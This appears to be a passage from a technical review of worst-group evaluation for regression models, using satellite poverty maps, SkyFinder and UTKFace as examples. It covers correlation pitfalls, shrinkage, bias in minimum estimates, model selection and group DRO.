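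Range restriction may also affect poverty maps. Algama, Chandana and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps*, predicted deprivation in 13,985 small administrative divisions of Sri Lanka from mobile-phone records and satellite data. Spearman's rank correlation, which is Pearson $r$ computed on ranks, was 0.756 among rural divisions and 0.516 among urban ones, whereas in PovertyMap the rural group has the lower correlation. All 1,925 divisions below the study's deprivation cut-off are rural, so the urban correlation may be lower because urban wealth covers a narrower range. Algama and colleagues mention this possible cause but did not test it. Publishing the RMSE and $s_y$ of each group would show whether urban errors are larger.

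A low correlation caused by range restriction is still a problem for anyone who has to rank the group's members. If villages differ little in wealth and the errors are as large as elsewhere, the map will often rank them in the wrong order. The low $r$ reflects this difficulty, but it is not evidence that the model predicts wealth levels less accurately there.

Defining groups by bins of the target, as Xu and colleagues do, restricts the range of the target within each group. Suppose true ages in one group are spread evenly from 60 to 65, and the model's RMSE is 7 years. The standard deviation of age in the group is only 1.44 years, so $R^2$ is about −22.5. If bins are one year wide and ages are recorded in whole years, every target in a group is identical, so neither $r$ nor $R^2$ is defined. MAE and RMSE remain usable in both cases.

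### Why a pooled correlation can be high when every group's is low

The pooled covariance of predictions and targets is the average covariance within groups plus the covariance between the group means, each weighted by group size. Differences between group means can therefore raise the pooled correlation even if the model ranks examples poorly within every group.

Take two equally large groups, urban and rural, in which both targets and predictions have variance 1 and correlation $\rho$. Let the means of both be $m$ in the urban group and $-m$ in the rural one. The pooled covariance is $\rho + m^2$, and both pooled variances are $1 + m^2$, so

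$$r_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{\rho + m^2}{1 + m^2}.$$

With $\rho = 0.45$ and $m^2 = 1.5$, this is $1.95/2.5 = 0.78$. The example is built to match PovertyMap's overall and worst-group correlations, but the real groups differ in size, spread and correlation.

In the same example, a rule that predicts $m$ for every urban village and $-m$ for every rural one has a pooled correlation of $\sqrt{1.5/2.5} = 0.77$. This rule cannot rank villages within either group, yet its pooled correlation is almost the same as the model's.

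Real satellite maps come close to this. Koh and colleagues report that mean urban wealth is positive in all 23 PovertyMap countries, while mean rural wealth is mostly negative. Aiken and colleagues trained one model to predict wealth from satellite images and another to predict only whether a place was urban. In Honduras, the urban model's predicted probabilities had a correlation of 0.77 with wealth, compared with 0.82 for the wealth model's predictions. In Peru, the figures were 0.77 and 0.83. In the United States, where income has little to do with urbanization, they were 0.28 and 0.72, so the wealth model there must have used other information.

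Separating urban from rural villages still leaves differences between countries within each group. The rural correlation in PovertyMap covers villages from four or five test countries at once, and average wealth varies from −0.4 to +0.8 between countries. A model can therefore get part of its rural score by telling richer countries from poorer ones.

A pooled correlation can also understate the correlation within each group. If the model in the constructed example had a correlation of 0.9 within each group but the same mean prediction in both, the pooled correlation would be $0.9/\sqrt{2.5} = 0.57$. That model would work well for an agency with separate urban and rural budgets but badly for one with a single national budget.

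### Averaging over groups

A group-averaged correlation leaves out the differences between groups, so it is 0.45 in the constructed example instead of 0.78. For RMSE, the pooled score differs from the group average even when all groups are equally large, because pooling averages the squared errors before taking the square root. Two groups of equal size with RMSEs of 1 and 7 have a group average of 4 but a pooled RMSE of 5. Papers that report an "average RMSE" should specify which of the two it is.

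Like a pooled score, a group average can improve while the worst group gets worse. *Anchor Data Augmentation* (Schneider, Goshtasbpour and Perez-Cruz, 2023) reports an example on the SkillCraft data. Compared with ERM, Manifold Mixup, which trains on blends of the network's internal features, lowered the average RMSE over the test leagues from 6.15 to 5.91 but raised the worst league's RMSE by 17%, from 7.91 to 9.26.

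### Alternatives to the minimum

The worst-group score depends entirely on one group, which may be small or unusual. With many groups, an evaluator can instead report a low percentile, as Koh and colleagues do for product reviewers. But at the 10th percentile of SkyFinder's 47 webcams, the model could fail completely on four webcams without affecting the score. The mean of the worst tenth would include those failures and still depend less on any one webcam than the worst-group score does. With only two groups, such as urban and rural, or the nine test states of Communities and Crime, a low percentile offers little or no advantage over the minimum.

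The gap between the best and worst groups describes inequality, but its size and direction depend on the score. In the table of invented groups, A is better by 0.40 in $r$, but B is better by 0.66 in RMSE. Reporting both groups' scores beside the gap shows whether a smaller gap came from making the better group worse.

A third option is to measure each group's error relative to a baseline. $R^2$ does this with the group's own mean, which is a demanding baseline for a new country because nobody knows that mean before collecting labels. The mean $c$ of the training targets is a baseline that is available in advance, and the corresponding score is

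$$1 - \frac{\text{MSE}}{s_y^2 + (\bar y - c)^2}.$$

Suppose the training mean is 2 below the mean of group A and equal to the mean of group B. Relative to the training mean, A then scores $1 - 1.19/5 = 0.76$, although its $R^2$ is −0.19, while B scores 0.25 on both measures. The worst group is therefore A by $R^2$ but B relative to the training mean. A's negative $R^2$ means that estimating its average wealth from a small survey and predicting that value for everyone in the group would beat the current model. Its score of 0.76 means that the model is much better than predicting the training mean, which requires no information about A. The relative regret described earlier uses an even stricter baseline, the lowest error that a model of the same type can reach in the group.

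### Predictions shrunk toward the mean

Models trained to minimize squared error usually make predictions that vary less than the targets. This follows from the formula for $R^2$: for a given $r$, the score is highest when $s_p = r\,s_y$. A line that predicts the model's output from the true value then has a slope of

$$\frac{r\,s_p}{s_y} = r^2.$$

If a model with $r = 0.87$ has this ideal spread, it predicts an average difference of about 7.6 points between two places that truly differ by 10 points.

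Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud (2025), in *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data*, measured this for satellite predictions of wealth at about 69,000 survey locations in 30 African countries. Their networks had an $R^2$ of 0.74 to 0.76 and an average slope of 0.79, close to the value the formula implies. Despite the high $R^2$, the networks overestimated the wealth of poor places and underestimated that of rich ones.

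One remedy is to change the training loss. Pettersson and colleagues tested a loss proposed by Ratledge and colleagues, which adds a penalty for the largest mean error in any fifth of the wealth distribution. The slope rose to 0.99, but $R^2$ fell to between 0.67 and 0.70. Most or all of that fall follows arithmetically from the wider spread of the predictions. If the original predictions had no offset, stretching them until their slope was 0.99 would lower $R^2$ to about 0.68 without changing the ranking of the villages. An evaluator who chose between the two models by $R^2$ or RMSE would therefore prefer the one that understates differences in wealth.

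Other remedies leave the model unchanged. Linear calibration fits $p = ky + m$ on held-out data and replaces each prediction with $(p - m)/k$. Applying the same calibration to all groups changes neither the pooled correlation nor the correlations within groups, so it would not change the score on a benchmark that uses $r$. A second correction, based on Tweedie's formula, shifts each prediction by an amount that depends on how common similar predictions are. For the average wealth of local regions, this raised the slope from 0.83 to 0.90 and lowered the MAE from 2.67 to 2.39 points on a 100-point index. In regions with at least 100 survey locations, the slope reached 0.99.

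These tests used random splits, so the data used to estimate the correction came from the same countries as the test data. In a country without a survey, the slope and offset may differ, and a correction learned elsewhere could make the predictions worse.

Shrinkage within a group is strongest where the correlation is lowest. If rural predictions have an $r$ of 0.45 and the spread that minimizes squared error, the slope of predicted on true wealth is only 0.20. Suppose rural wealth is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the predictions are also normal with mean 0, and the poverty line is −1. About 16% of villages are below the line, but only about 1% of the predictions are. A count of poor villages based on these predictions would miss nearly all of them, even though the average prediction is correct.

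### Matching the score to the use

| Use | Score to compare between groups | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the poorest villages within each group | Share of the poorest villages found at the planned budget; rank correlation | Only the order within the group matters |
| Choosing the poorest villages nationally | Share of each group's eligible villages on the national list; mean signed error of each group | An offset in one group moves aid to or from it |
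| Estimating wealth levels | MAE or RMSE, with the mean signed error | Offset and scale matter as much as order |
| Comparing regions or measuring change | Error and slope of the regional means | Shrinkage makes differences look too small |

Correlation is a natural choice when predictions are used for ranking. *Generating Interpretable Poverty Maps using Object Detection in Satellite Images* (2020) uses the squared correlation partly because aid programs with a fixed budget start with the poorest and continue until the money runs out. Rescaling all the predictions does not change who receives aid under this rule. The argument holds for a single ranking, but it fails when the evaluator computes the correlation within each group and the agency ranks across groups.

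For example, five rural villages might have wealth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and five urban ones 3.5, 4.5, 5.5, 6.5 and 7.5. The model overestimates every rural village by 2 and underestimates every urban one by 1, so it ranks the villages perfectly within each group. The three poorest villages are the rural ones with wealth 1, 2 and 3, but the three lowest predictions are 2.5, 3 and 3.5, which belong to two urban villages and one rural one. The worst-group correlation is 1, yet two of the three poorest villages receive nothing.

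Correlation also gives weight to the whole range of wealth, while an aid program depends on what happens near its cut-off. Algama and colleagues therefore measure recall at a budget of $k$ areas. If $S_k$ is the set of the $k$ poorest areas and $\hat S_k$ the set of $k$ areas that the model ranks as poorest,

$$\text{Recall@}k = \frac{|\hat S_k \cap S_k|}{k}.$$

Since both sets have $k$ members, this is also the precision, the share of selected areas that belong on the list. With a budget for a quarter of all divisions, the random forest found 83% of the poorest quarter. Ranking divisions by how dark they are at night found 45%, and random selection would find 25%.

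Holding out one province at a time and selecting the poorest quarter within it gave widely varying recall. Recall was 94% in Western Province, the country's most urbanized and commercially active region, but 58% in Uva and 46% in Northern Province, a poor region affected by conflict. With a budget for three quarters of the areas, recall in Northern Province rose to 97%, but random selection would reach 75%. Comparing recall between groups therefore requires the same budget share in each.

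The target for the Sri Lankan figures is an asset index that identified only 17 of the 25 poorest districts by consumption, so high recall on it does not guarantee that aid reaches those with the least to spend. Algama and colleagues also could not determine whether their image features had been trained on labels from the held-out areas, which might have made the test too easy. Every area counts equally in the score, so it does not measure how many poor people are reached.

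Aiken and colleagues simulated aid programs in their ten countries and found that targeting was generally less accurate within urban or rural areas than nationwide. For programs aimed at the poorest 20% of places, recall ranged across countries from 54% to 71% nationwide, 46% to 65% within urban areas, and 38% to 73% within rural areas. An agency that relied on a national accuracy figure to plan a city-only program would usually select more of the wrong neighborhoods than it expected.

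In every country, the models underestimated urban wealth and overestimated rural wealth on average, as would happen if predictions shrank toward the national mean. In eight countries, rural places received too small a share of the aid from national programs, by about 1 to 5 percentage points. In Peru, 97.4% of the truly poorest fifth of places were rural, compared with 92.4% of the places the model selected.

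In the Philippines and the United States, the error was the opposite: the rural share was too high by 3.3 and 2.1 points. Urbanization predicts wealth less well in these countries, and Aiken and colleagues suggest that the models missed poor urban areas because their predictions linked buildings and roads to wealth. Shrinkage and this reliance on urbanization shift aid in opposite directions, so the two errors can cancel out and leave the rural share close to correct. An evaluator should therefore also check which places the model selected within each group.

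Aiken and colleagues tested two corrections. The first added one constant to all urban predictions and another to all rural ones, so that each group's mean matched the survey data. Adding a constant cannot change the correlation within either group, and the correction raised the national $R^2$ by at most 0.02. It often brought the allocation of aid closer to the correct one. But it moved aid toward rural areas in every country, which could worsen the errors in the Philippines and the United States. The second correction used separate cut-offs for urban and rural places, based on the share of each that was poor in the training data. The resulting rural shares did not differ significantly from the correct ones in any of the ten countries.

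Both corrections require each place to be labelled urban or rural. When Aiken and colleagues used labels predicted from the satellite images, the first correction gave no significant improvement in most countries and the second did not reduce the misallocation. Both corrections also require survey data from the country concerned to set the offsets or cut-offs, and a country without a survey has no such data.

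## Estimating the worst group's score and choosing a model by it

The evaluator has only a sample of test examples from each group, so some groups look worse than they are by chance. The worst-group score is the score of the group that looks worst, which makes it too pessimistic on average.

### Why the lowest estimate is too low

Let $\hat S_g$ be an unbiased estimate of the true score $S_g$. The lowest estimate can never exceed the estimate for the group that is truly worst, so

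$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_g \hat S_g\big] \le \min_g S_g .$$

For an error, the same argument shows that the largest estimate is too high on average.

Suppose a model has a true correlation of 0.6 in each of ten groups, and the evaluator tests 50 examples per group. Fisher's transformation, $z = \tfrac12 \ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$, makes the estimates nearly normal with a standard error of $1/\sqrt{n-3}$, if predictions and targets are jointly normal. Here the true $z$ is 0.693 and the standard error is $1/\sqrt{47} = 0.146$. The lowest of ten independent normal values is on average 1.54 standard errors below the mean, at $z = 0.469$, which corresponds to an $r$ of about 0.44. The highest is about 0.72, so the evaluator would see a gap of almost 0.3 between the best and worst groups even though the true correlation is the same in every group.

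The table gives the typical lowest correlation when every group's true correlation is 0.6.

| Test examples per group | 2 groups | 10 groups | 50 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| 200 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| 1,000 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.55 |

The bias is small if one group is far worse than the others, because that group will have the worst estimate almost every time. An evaluator can check this by estimating how bad the worst group would look if the model performed equally well on all groups. On the SkyFinder photographs, Xu and colleagues found that ERM had an MAE of 3.41 °C averaged over the 47 webcams and 5.95 °C for the worst one. The test set has 6,766 images, or about 144 per webcam. If the absolute errors within a webcam have a standard deviation of 3.4 °C, the worst of 47 equally difficult webcams would typically show an MAE of about 4.0 °C. Chance would then explain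 about a quarter of the gap between the average and the worst webcam, or more if many of the images are near-duplicates.

The combinations of age and ethnicity in UTKFace are a much worse case. In cells where ERM had no training data, its MAE was 9.83 years on average and 73.56 years in the worst cell. The worst-cell figure almost certainly comes from a single face, as explained earlier. The paper doesn't report how many test images each cell has. With 3,730 test faces, five ethnic groups and ages from 1 to 116, cells one year wide would hold about six faces on average, and probably fewer at the ages missing from training. An error of 73.56 years on one face could come from a wrong age label as easily as from the model.

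Xu and colleagues also report a standard deviation of 7.3 years for this score over five training runs. This measures how much retraining changes the worst prediction, but it doesn't measure how well one face represents its cell. A reweighting method scored 62.10 years, more than 11 years better than ERM, but the improvement may be on one photograph.

### Making the estimate more reliable

The evaluator can set a minimum group size based on the precision the decision requires. With a true $r$ of 0.6, 50 independent examples give a 95% interval of roughly 0.39 to 0.75, and about 160 are needed to get within 0.1 on either side. The evaluator should merge groups below the minimum with similar ones or list them as too small to score. Dropping them without reporting them would leave out the groups most likely to have had little training data as well.

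These intervals assume independent examples, which is rarely true of grouped data. In the default split of PovertyMap-WILDS, Crasto and Rolf count 2,455 rural and 1,473 urban test villages. If the villages were independent, a rural correlation of 0.46 would have a standard error of about 0.016. The standard deviation of the rural scores across folds is three to four times as large, because villages in one country share many of the same errors and each fold tests different countries.

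A cluster bootstrap takes this into account by resampling whole clusters, such as countries, patients or days:

1. List the clusters in the test set and draw the same number at random with replacement. A cluster drawn twice counts twice.
2. Compute every group's score on the resampled data.
3. Repeat this at least 1,000 times, and take the middle 95% of each group's scores as its interval.

With only four or five test countries, the bootstrap has too few clusters to be reliable, and publishing each country's score is more informative. The bootstrap also does not remove the bias of the minimum. An evaluator could estimate this bias by subtracting the observed minimum from the average resampled minimum, but in the example of ten equal groups, correcting for the estimate would remove only about 40% of the bias.

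Shrinkage pulls uncertain estimates toward the average. If $\bar z$ is the mean of the transformed correlations, $s^2$ their observed variance and $\sigma^2$ the squared standard error of each one, the adjusted estimate is

$$\tilde z_g = \bar z + \max\!\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{\sigma^2}{s^2}\right)(z_g - \bar z).$$

Suppose ten groups of 50 have a mean $z$ of 0.69, and about half of the observed variance is sampling noise. Shrinkage then moves a group with an observed $r$ of 0.38 to about 0.49. If noise accounts for all the variance, every group gets the same estimate. Shrinkage lowers the average error of the estimates, but it also makes a small, truly bad group look better than it is, so the raw scores should appear next to the adjusted ones.

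Checking many groups at once requires wider intervals for some claims. To claim that every group scores at least some value, an evaluator can compute an ordinary one-sided 95% lower limit for each group and report the smallest. This needs no correction, because the smallest limit is at most the limit for the truly worst group. A claim that some group scores *below* a value does need a correction. With ten equal groups, the chance that at least one ordinary upper limit falls below the true score is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or 40%. The Bonferroni correction lowers the error rate per group from 5% to 0.5%, which widens the margin from 1.64 to 2.58 standard errors.

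Another option is to identify the worst group on validation data and score it on the test data. This gives an unbiased score for the chosen group, which would be 0.6 in the example above. But the choice may be wrong, so the result tends to be slightly better than the score of the truly worst group.

### Averages over folds and seeds

With several folds, the evaluator can take the minimum before or after averaging. If $r_{kg}$ is the correlation of group $g$ in fold $k$, then

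$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \min_g r_{kg} \;\le\; \min_g \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_{kg},$$

because in each fold the minimum is at most the score of any particular group. Suppose the urban and rural correlations are 0.40 and 0.60 in one fold and 0.60 and 0.40 in another. The mean of the minimums is 0.40, while the minimum of the means is 0.50. The 0.40 is the worst-group score to expect in a new set of countries, and the 0.50 shows that neither setting is consistently worse. For an error, the mean of the maximums is at least as high as the maximum of the means.

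Koh and colleagues take the minimum across groups before averaging, which penalizes a method with erratic results even if its average in each group is unchanged. If two groups have equal means and independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, the mean of the minimums is 0.03 below the group means, and with a standard deviation of 0.10 it is 0.06 below.

Papers also differ in what they report in parentheses after a score. For ERM on PovertyMap, Koh and colleagues give 0.45 (0.06), where 0.06 is the standard deviation over five folds, and Crasto and Rolf give 0.45 (0.03), where 0.03 is the standard error of the mean. Since $0.06/\sqrt5 = 0.027$, the two results agree almost exactly, but a reader who took both figures for the same quantity would think the later experiment was twice as precise.

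Repeating a run with another random seed changes the initial weights and the order of the training examples but keeps the same data. Changing the fold also changes the countries used for training and testing. Crasto and Rolf average over five folds for PovertyMap and three seeds for their other datasets, so the standard errors within one table measure different sources of variation. A small standard error over seeds shows that the result is reproducible on those test examples, but not that it would hold for other countries.

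If folds contribute a variance of $\sigma_f^2$ and seeds $\sigma_s^2$, the mean over $K$ folds with $m$ seeds each has a variance of about

$$\frac{\sigma_f^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma_s^2}{Km}.$$

Suppose $\sigma_f$ is 0.05 and $\sigma_s$ is 0.03. With five folds, raising the number of seeds from one to five lowers the standard error only from 0.026 to 0.023. Extra seeds help much more when the evaluator compares two methods on the same folds, because most of the variation between folds then cancels.

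### Comparing two methods fold by fold

Subtracting one method's score from the other's within each fold, as recommended earlier, can change the conclusion of a comparison. The scores below are invented.

| Fold | ERM | New method | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| D | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.03 |
| E | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.03 |
| Mean | 0.450 | 0.484 | 0.034 |
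| Standard deviation | 0.060 | 0.059 | 0.011 |

A reader given only the means and standard deviations would compute a difference of 0.034 with a standard error of 0.038, which looks like chance. The standard error of the paired differences is $0.011/\sqrt5 = 0.005$. With five folds, the 95% interval is the mean gain plus or minus 2.78 standard errors, or 0.02 to 0.05. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger because the folds share much of their training data. Counting only how many folds improved is too weak a test, since even five out of five gives a two-sided p-value of 0.06.

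Large gains can be detected without pairing the scores by fold. The location-aware model of Crasto and Rolf raised the worst-group correlation from 0.45 to 0.57, a gain of 0.12 with an unpaired standard error of about 0.04. A simpler model in the same comparison, which appends an encoding of the coordinates to the image features, scored 0.48 (0.04). Its gain of 0.03 is smaller than the unpaired standard error of 0.05, so we would need to compare the scores fold by fold to tell whether it is real.

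With a single test set, the evaluator can make a paired comparison of two methods by resampling clusters and computing both methods' worst-group scores on each resample. The worst group may differ between the methods, so the evaluator should also report the difference within each group. Otherwise, a higher worst-group score could hide a decline in a group that used to do well.

### Different scores for the same baseline

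CORAL, a method that makes a network's internal features statistically similar across domains, had a worst-group correlation of 0.44 on PovertyMap in Koh and colleagues' experiments and 0.39 in Crasto and Rolf's. This 0.05 difference is larger than Crasto and Rolf's 0.04 improvement over the best earlier entry on the WILDS leaderboard.

Since the two ERM scores agree, the drop probably either has a cause specific to CORAL or is due to chance. Chance is plausible because the later CORAL score has a standard error of 0.05, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.11 over the five folds, so one or two failed runs could account for the drop.

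The domain labels may also differ. Koh and colleagues define the domains of PovertyMap by country and by urban or rural setting, while Crasto and Rolf use only the setting. Training the network to represent urban and rural images similarly could remove information about wealth, whereas aligning countries might do less harm. The weight of the CORAL penalty is another possible cause, since Crasto and Rolf report neither its value nor any tuning of it. Running both sets of domain labels on the same folds, with several seeds and penalty weights, could test both explanations.

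The discrepancy is even larger on the SkillCraft data. ERM's RMSE in the worst league was 10.18 in the experiments of Yao and colleagues but 7.91 in those of Schneider and colleagues, although the averages were close. Manifold Mixup's 9.26 would look like an improvement over the first result but is clearly worse than the second. Developers of a new method therefore have to run the baselines themselves, on the same splits and with the same code.

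Xu and colleagues report identical overall errors for ERM and their two methods (14.02, 12.65 and 13.11 years) in two different experiments on UTKFace, one with certain age ranges removed from training and one with a random tenth of the training data. One table probably repeats figures from the other, which casts some doubt on the errors for removed age ranges cited earlier.

### Choosing among models

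Training produces many candidate models, because the developer can vary the settings and stop at different points. Crasto and Rolf train each PovertyMap model for 200 passes through the data and keep the version with the highest validation correlation. The selected model depends on the validation examples, the selection criterion, the number of candidates and the available group labels.

In-distribution (ID) validation uses new examples from the training groups. It suits a model that will be used on known groups, but it can favor one that has learned details specific to the training countries. Out-of-distribution (OOD) validation uses groups that appear in neither training nor testing. The default PovertyMap split sets aside 3,963 villages for this. However, the model cannot learn from the validation countries, and they may not resemble the test countries.

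The average is a stable criterion for choosing a model, but it can miss differences in worst-group error. On their smaller version of PovertyMap, Xu and colleagues tested 12 settings of F-MDS, a reweighting method that shares information between attributes with similar image features. Two settings had the same overall MAE of 0.488, but their MAEs in the worst country were 0.641 and 0.670. The paper's main result uses the setting with 0.670.

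However, selecting by the worst country would be difficult in this dataset. The validation set has 475 images from 20 countries, or about 24 per country. If the absolute errors have a standard deviation of 0.4, each country's MAE has a standard error of about 0.08. The worst-country errors of the 12 settings differed by at most 0.034 on the test set. Some of the noise cancels because every setting predicts the same images, but the choice would still depend heavily on chance. A reasonable compromise is to choose the setting with the best worst-group score among those whose average error is within one standard error of the lowest.

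The number of settings tried also affects the comparison. On UTKFace, Xu and colleagues report these errors:

| Model | Overall MAE, years | MAE in the worst ethnic group, years |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 7.39 | 9.19 |
| F-MDS, main result | 7.22 | 8.71 |
| F-MDS, setting given in the appendix | 7.32 | 8.93 |

The main result has the lowest overall MAE of 12 settings, while the setting that the appendix describes as standard improves on ERM by only about half as much in both columns. The mean overall MAE of the 12 settings is 7.38, almost the same as ERM's. If all 12 were equally good, and each five-seed average had a standard error of about 0.045, the best would still appear 0.07 years better than the mean by chance, which is nearly half of the observed 0.16. The paper does not explain how the main setting was chosen. Selection by test error cannot be the whole explanation, because the main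 result for its other method, L-MDS, is not the best in its own set of trials. For a fair comparison, the developer should give ERM and every other method the same number of trials and choose among those trials by the same validation rule.

Methods can need group labels at different stages. ERM trains without them, but choosing an ERM model by its worst-group score requires them in the validation set. The methods of Xu and colleagues need the attribute of every training example. Crasto and Rolf use urban and rural labels in training and only coordinates afterward. If a method's settings were chosen with group labels, the ERM model it is compared with should be too. Otherwise, some of the method's apparent benefit may come from better selection.

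Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, introduced DomainBed, a collection of image classification tasks with unseen test domains. They gave each algorithm the same tuning budget and found that carefully tuned ERM did about as well on average as methods designed for new domains. They argued that a domain generalization algorithm is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings.

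Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared 20 algorithms on 12 datasets in *Change is Hard* and found that the algorithms helped with some kinds of subpopulation shift but not others. Choosing models by worst-class accuracy worked surprisingly well, even without group labels.

Neither study included regression, which has no classes and so no worst-class accuracy to select by. The closest substitute is the error in the worst bin of the target, but selecting by it can favor a model that fits noise in the extreme bins. Cai and Ye's experiments on validation splits, described earlier, include regression but compare average performance. Xu and colleagues compare training methods by their worst groups but do not test different selection rules, so there is still no regression counterpart to the finding about worst-class accuracy.

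### What to report

A report on worst-group performance should contain:

- the definition of the groups, and the number of training, validation and test examples and of independent clusters in each
- every group's score with an interval, next to the pooled and worst-group scores, and the name of the worst group in each fold
- whether the minimum was taken before or after averaging, and whether the stated variation is a standard deviation or a standard error, over folds or over seeds
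- the paired difference from ERM in each fold, with both methods run in the same code
- the validation data, the selection criterion, the settings tried for each method, and the group labels used at each stage
- the prediction, true value, group and cluster of every test example, where privacy permits, so that others can compute a different score or regroup the data without training the model again

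## Training on the worst group: reweighting and group DRO

ERM gives every training example the same weight, so a small group has little influence on the fitted model. The simplest remedy is to give its examples more weight. If $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$, $g_i$ its group and $n_g$ the number of training examples in group $g$, reweighted training minimizes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_{g_i}\,\ell_i, \qquad w_g \propto \frac{1}{n_g^{\alpha}}.$$

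Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives ERM, $\alpha = 1$ gives inverse-frequency weighting, and $\alpha = 1/2$ gives the milder square-root form. The table shows the effect on the earlier example of 95 urban and 5 rural villages.

| Weighting | Weight of a rural village relative to an urban one | Rural share of the total weight | Effective number of villages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 5% | 100 |
| Square-root | 4.4 | 19% | 72 |
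| Inverse-frequency | 19 | 50% | 19 |

The effective number of examples is $(\sum_i w_i)^2 / \sum_i w_i^2$, which is how many equally weighted examples would give an equally precise average. With inverse-frequency weights, five villages determine half of the training loss, and a mistake in one of their labels can noticeably change the model. The square-root form almost quadruples the rural share while losing much less precision.

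Using fixed weights also means assuming that the smallest groups are the ones that need help. Sagawa and colleagues tested this on three classification tasks by drawing training examples from each group equally often, which is equivalent on average to inverse-frequency weighting. Worst-group accuracy rose from 63.7% to 88.0% on bird photographs and from 47.8% to 83.3% on celebrity photographs. On pairs of sentences, classified by whether one follows from or contradicts the other, worst-group accuracy fell from 66.4% to 64.8%, apparently because training overemphasized a rare group at the expense of the others. Group DRO, which adjusts the weights during training, reached 91.4% on the bird photographs, 88.9% on the celebrity photographs and 77.7% on the sentence pairs.

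If the loss is a convex function of the model's parameters, as in linear regression, the model with the lowest worst-group loss also minimizes the weighted average loss for some choice of group weights. But finding these weights is as hard as solving the worst-group problem itself. For neural networks, whose loss is not convex, such weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues construct a case with two data points in which the best model has a worst loss of 0.6, but minimizing the weighted average gives a model with a worst loss of 1, whatever the weights.

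### The group DRO algorithm

Let $L_g(\theta)$ be the average training loss of group $g$ for a model with parameters $\theta$. Group DRO solves

$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta) = \min_\theta \max_{q} \sum_g q_g L_g(\theta),$$

where the weights $q_g$ are nonnegative and add up to 1. By the earlier argument about mixtures of groups, the two sides are equal. Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, write out the updates in full. Without their extension for uncertainty within groups, the procedure is:

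1. Start with a weight for each group, such as its share of the training data.
2. Compute the current loss $L_g$ of each group.
3. Multiply each weight $q_g$ by $\exp(\eta_q L_g)$, where $\eta_q$ is a small step size, and divide all the weights by their sum.
4. Change the parameters by $-\eta_\theta \sum_g q_g \nabla L_g(\theta)$, an ordinary gradient step on the weighted loss.
5. Repeat from step 2.

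Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 1 and 4, and $\eta_q$ is 0.01. After one step, the weight of the worse group is 0.507. If the losses stayed the same for 100 steps, that weight would be 0.95. As training lowers the worse group's loss, it may raise the other's, and the shift in weight slows or reverses.

An earlier version of the algorithm trained only on the worst group at each step, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable in some settings. With gradual updates, they could prove convergence for convex losses. The error of the averaged parameters shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps. Each pass through the data takes less than 5% longer than in ordinary training.

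In regression, the right step size depends on the units of the target. If the target in the example were ten times larger, the squared errors would be 100 and 400, and one step with $\eta_q = 0.01$ would raise the worse group's weight from 0.5 to 0.95. Developers should therefore standardize the target or tune $\eta_q$ for each dataset.

### Why large networks need regularization

A large neural network can fit every training example almost perfectly. The average training loss and the maximum group loss are then both close to zero, so group DRO has little left to improve. Poor test performance in the worst group comes from overfitting, which does not show up in the training loss.

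Sagawa and colleagues therefore limited how closely the network could fit the data. They either raised the $\ell_2$ penalty on large parameter values from the usual 0.0001 to 0.1 or 1, or stopped training early. The table gives the resulting worst-group test accuracies.

| Training | Birds, ERM | Birds, group DRO | Celebrities, ERM | Celebrities, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default penalty, trained to convergence | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
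| Strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

Regularization alone lowered ERM's worst-group accuracy, because a model that cannot fit all the data loses accuracy on the small groups first. On the sentence pairs, a stronger penalty did not help, but group DRO with early stopping reached a worst-group accuracy of 77.7%, compared with 66.0% for ERM with early stopping.

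The model still overfits small groups more than large ones. With the strong penalty, the gap between training and test accuracy was 15.4 points in the smallest bird group and 1.0 in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues compensated by minimizing the largest value of $L_g + C/\sqrt{n_g}$ across groups, where $C$ is a constant that the developer tunes. With $C = 2$, the added term is 0.27 for a group of 56 images and 0.04 for a group of 2,500. Worst-group accuracy on the birds rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

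The same reasoning applies to regression, because a large network can also memorize real-valued targets, including their noise. Xu and colleagues trained their image models for 400 passes through the data with the default penalty of 0.0001, so their results may understate how well group DRO performs with stronger regularization.

### When the noisiest group dominates

As noted earlier, a method that concentrates on the group with the largest loss may pick the noisiest one. Suppose a model can only predict a constant $c$. Group A has mean 0 and variance 1, and group B has mean 1 and variance 4. The errors are

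$$\text{MSE}_A = c^2 + 1, \qquad \text{MSE}_B = (c-1)^2 + 4.$$

For any $c$ below 2, B has the larger error, so group DRO minimizes B's error alone, which gives B's mean, $c = 1$. Compared with $c = 0.5$, this lowers B's MSE by 6%, from 4.25 to 4, and raises A's by 60%, from 1.25 to 2.

Two other aims avoid this by subtracting a fixed amount $k_g$ from each group's loss before comparing groups:

$$\min_f \max_g \big[L_g(f) - k_g\big].$$

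| Aim | $k_g$ | $k_A$, $k_B$ | Best $c$ | MSE in A, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest worst MSE | 0 | 0, 0 | 1 | 2, 4 |
| Lowest worst regret | Lowest achievable MSE | 1, 4 | 0.5 | 1.25, 4.25 |
| Highest minimum explained variance | MSE of always predicting zero | 1, 5 | 0 | 1, 5 |

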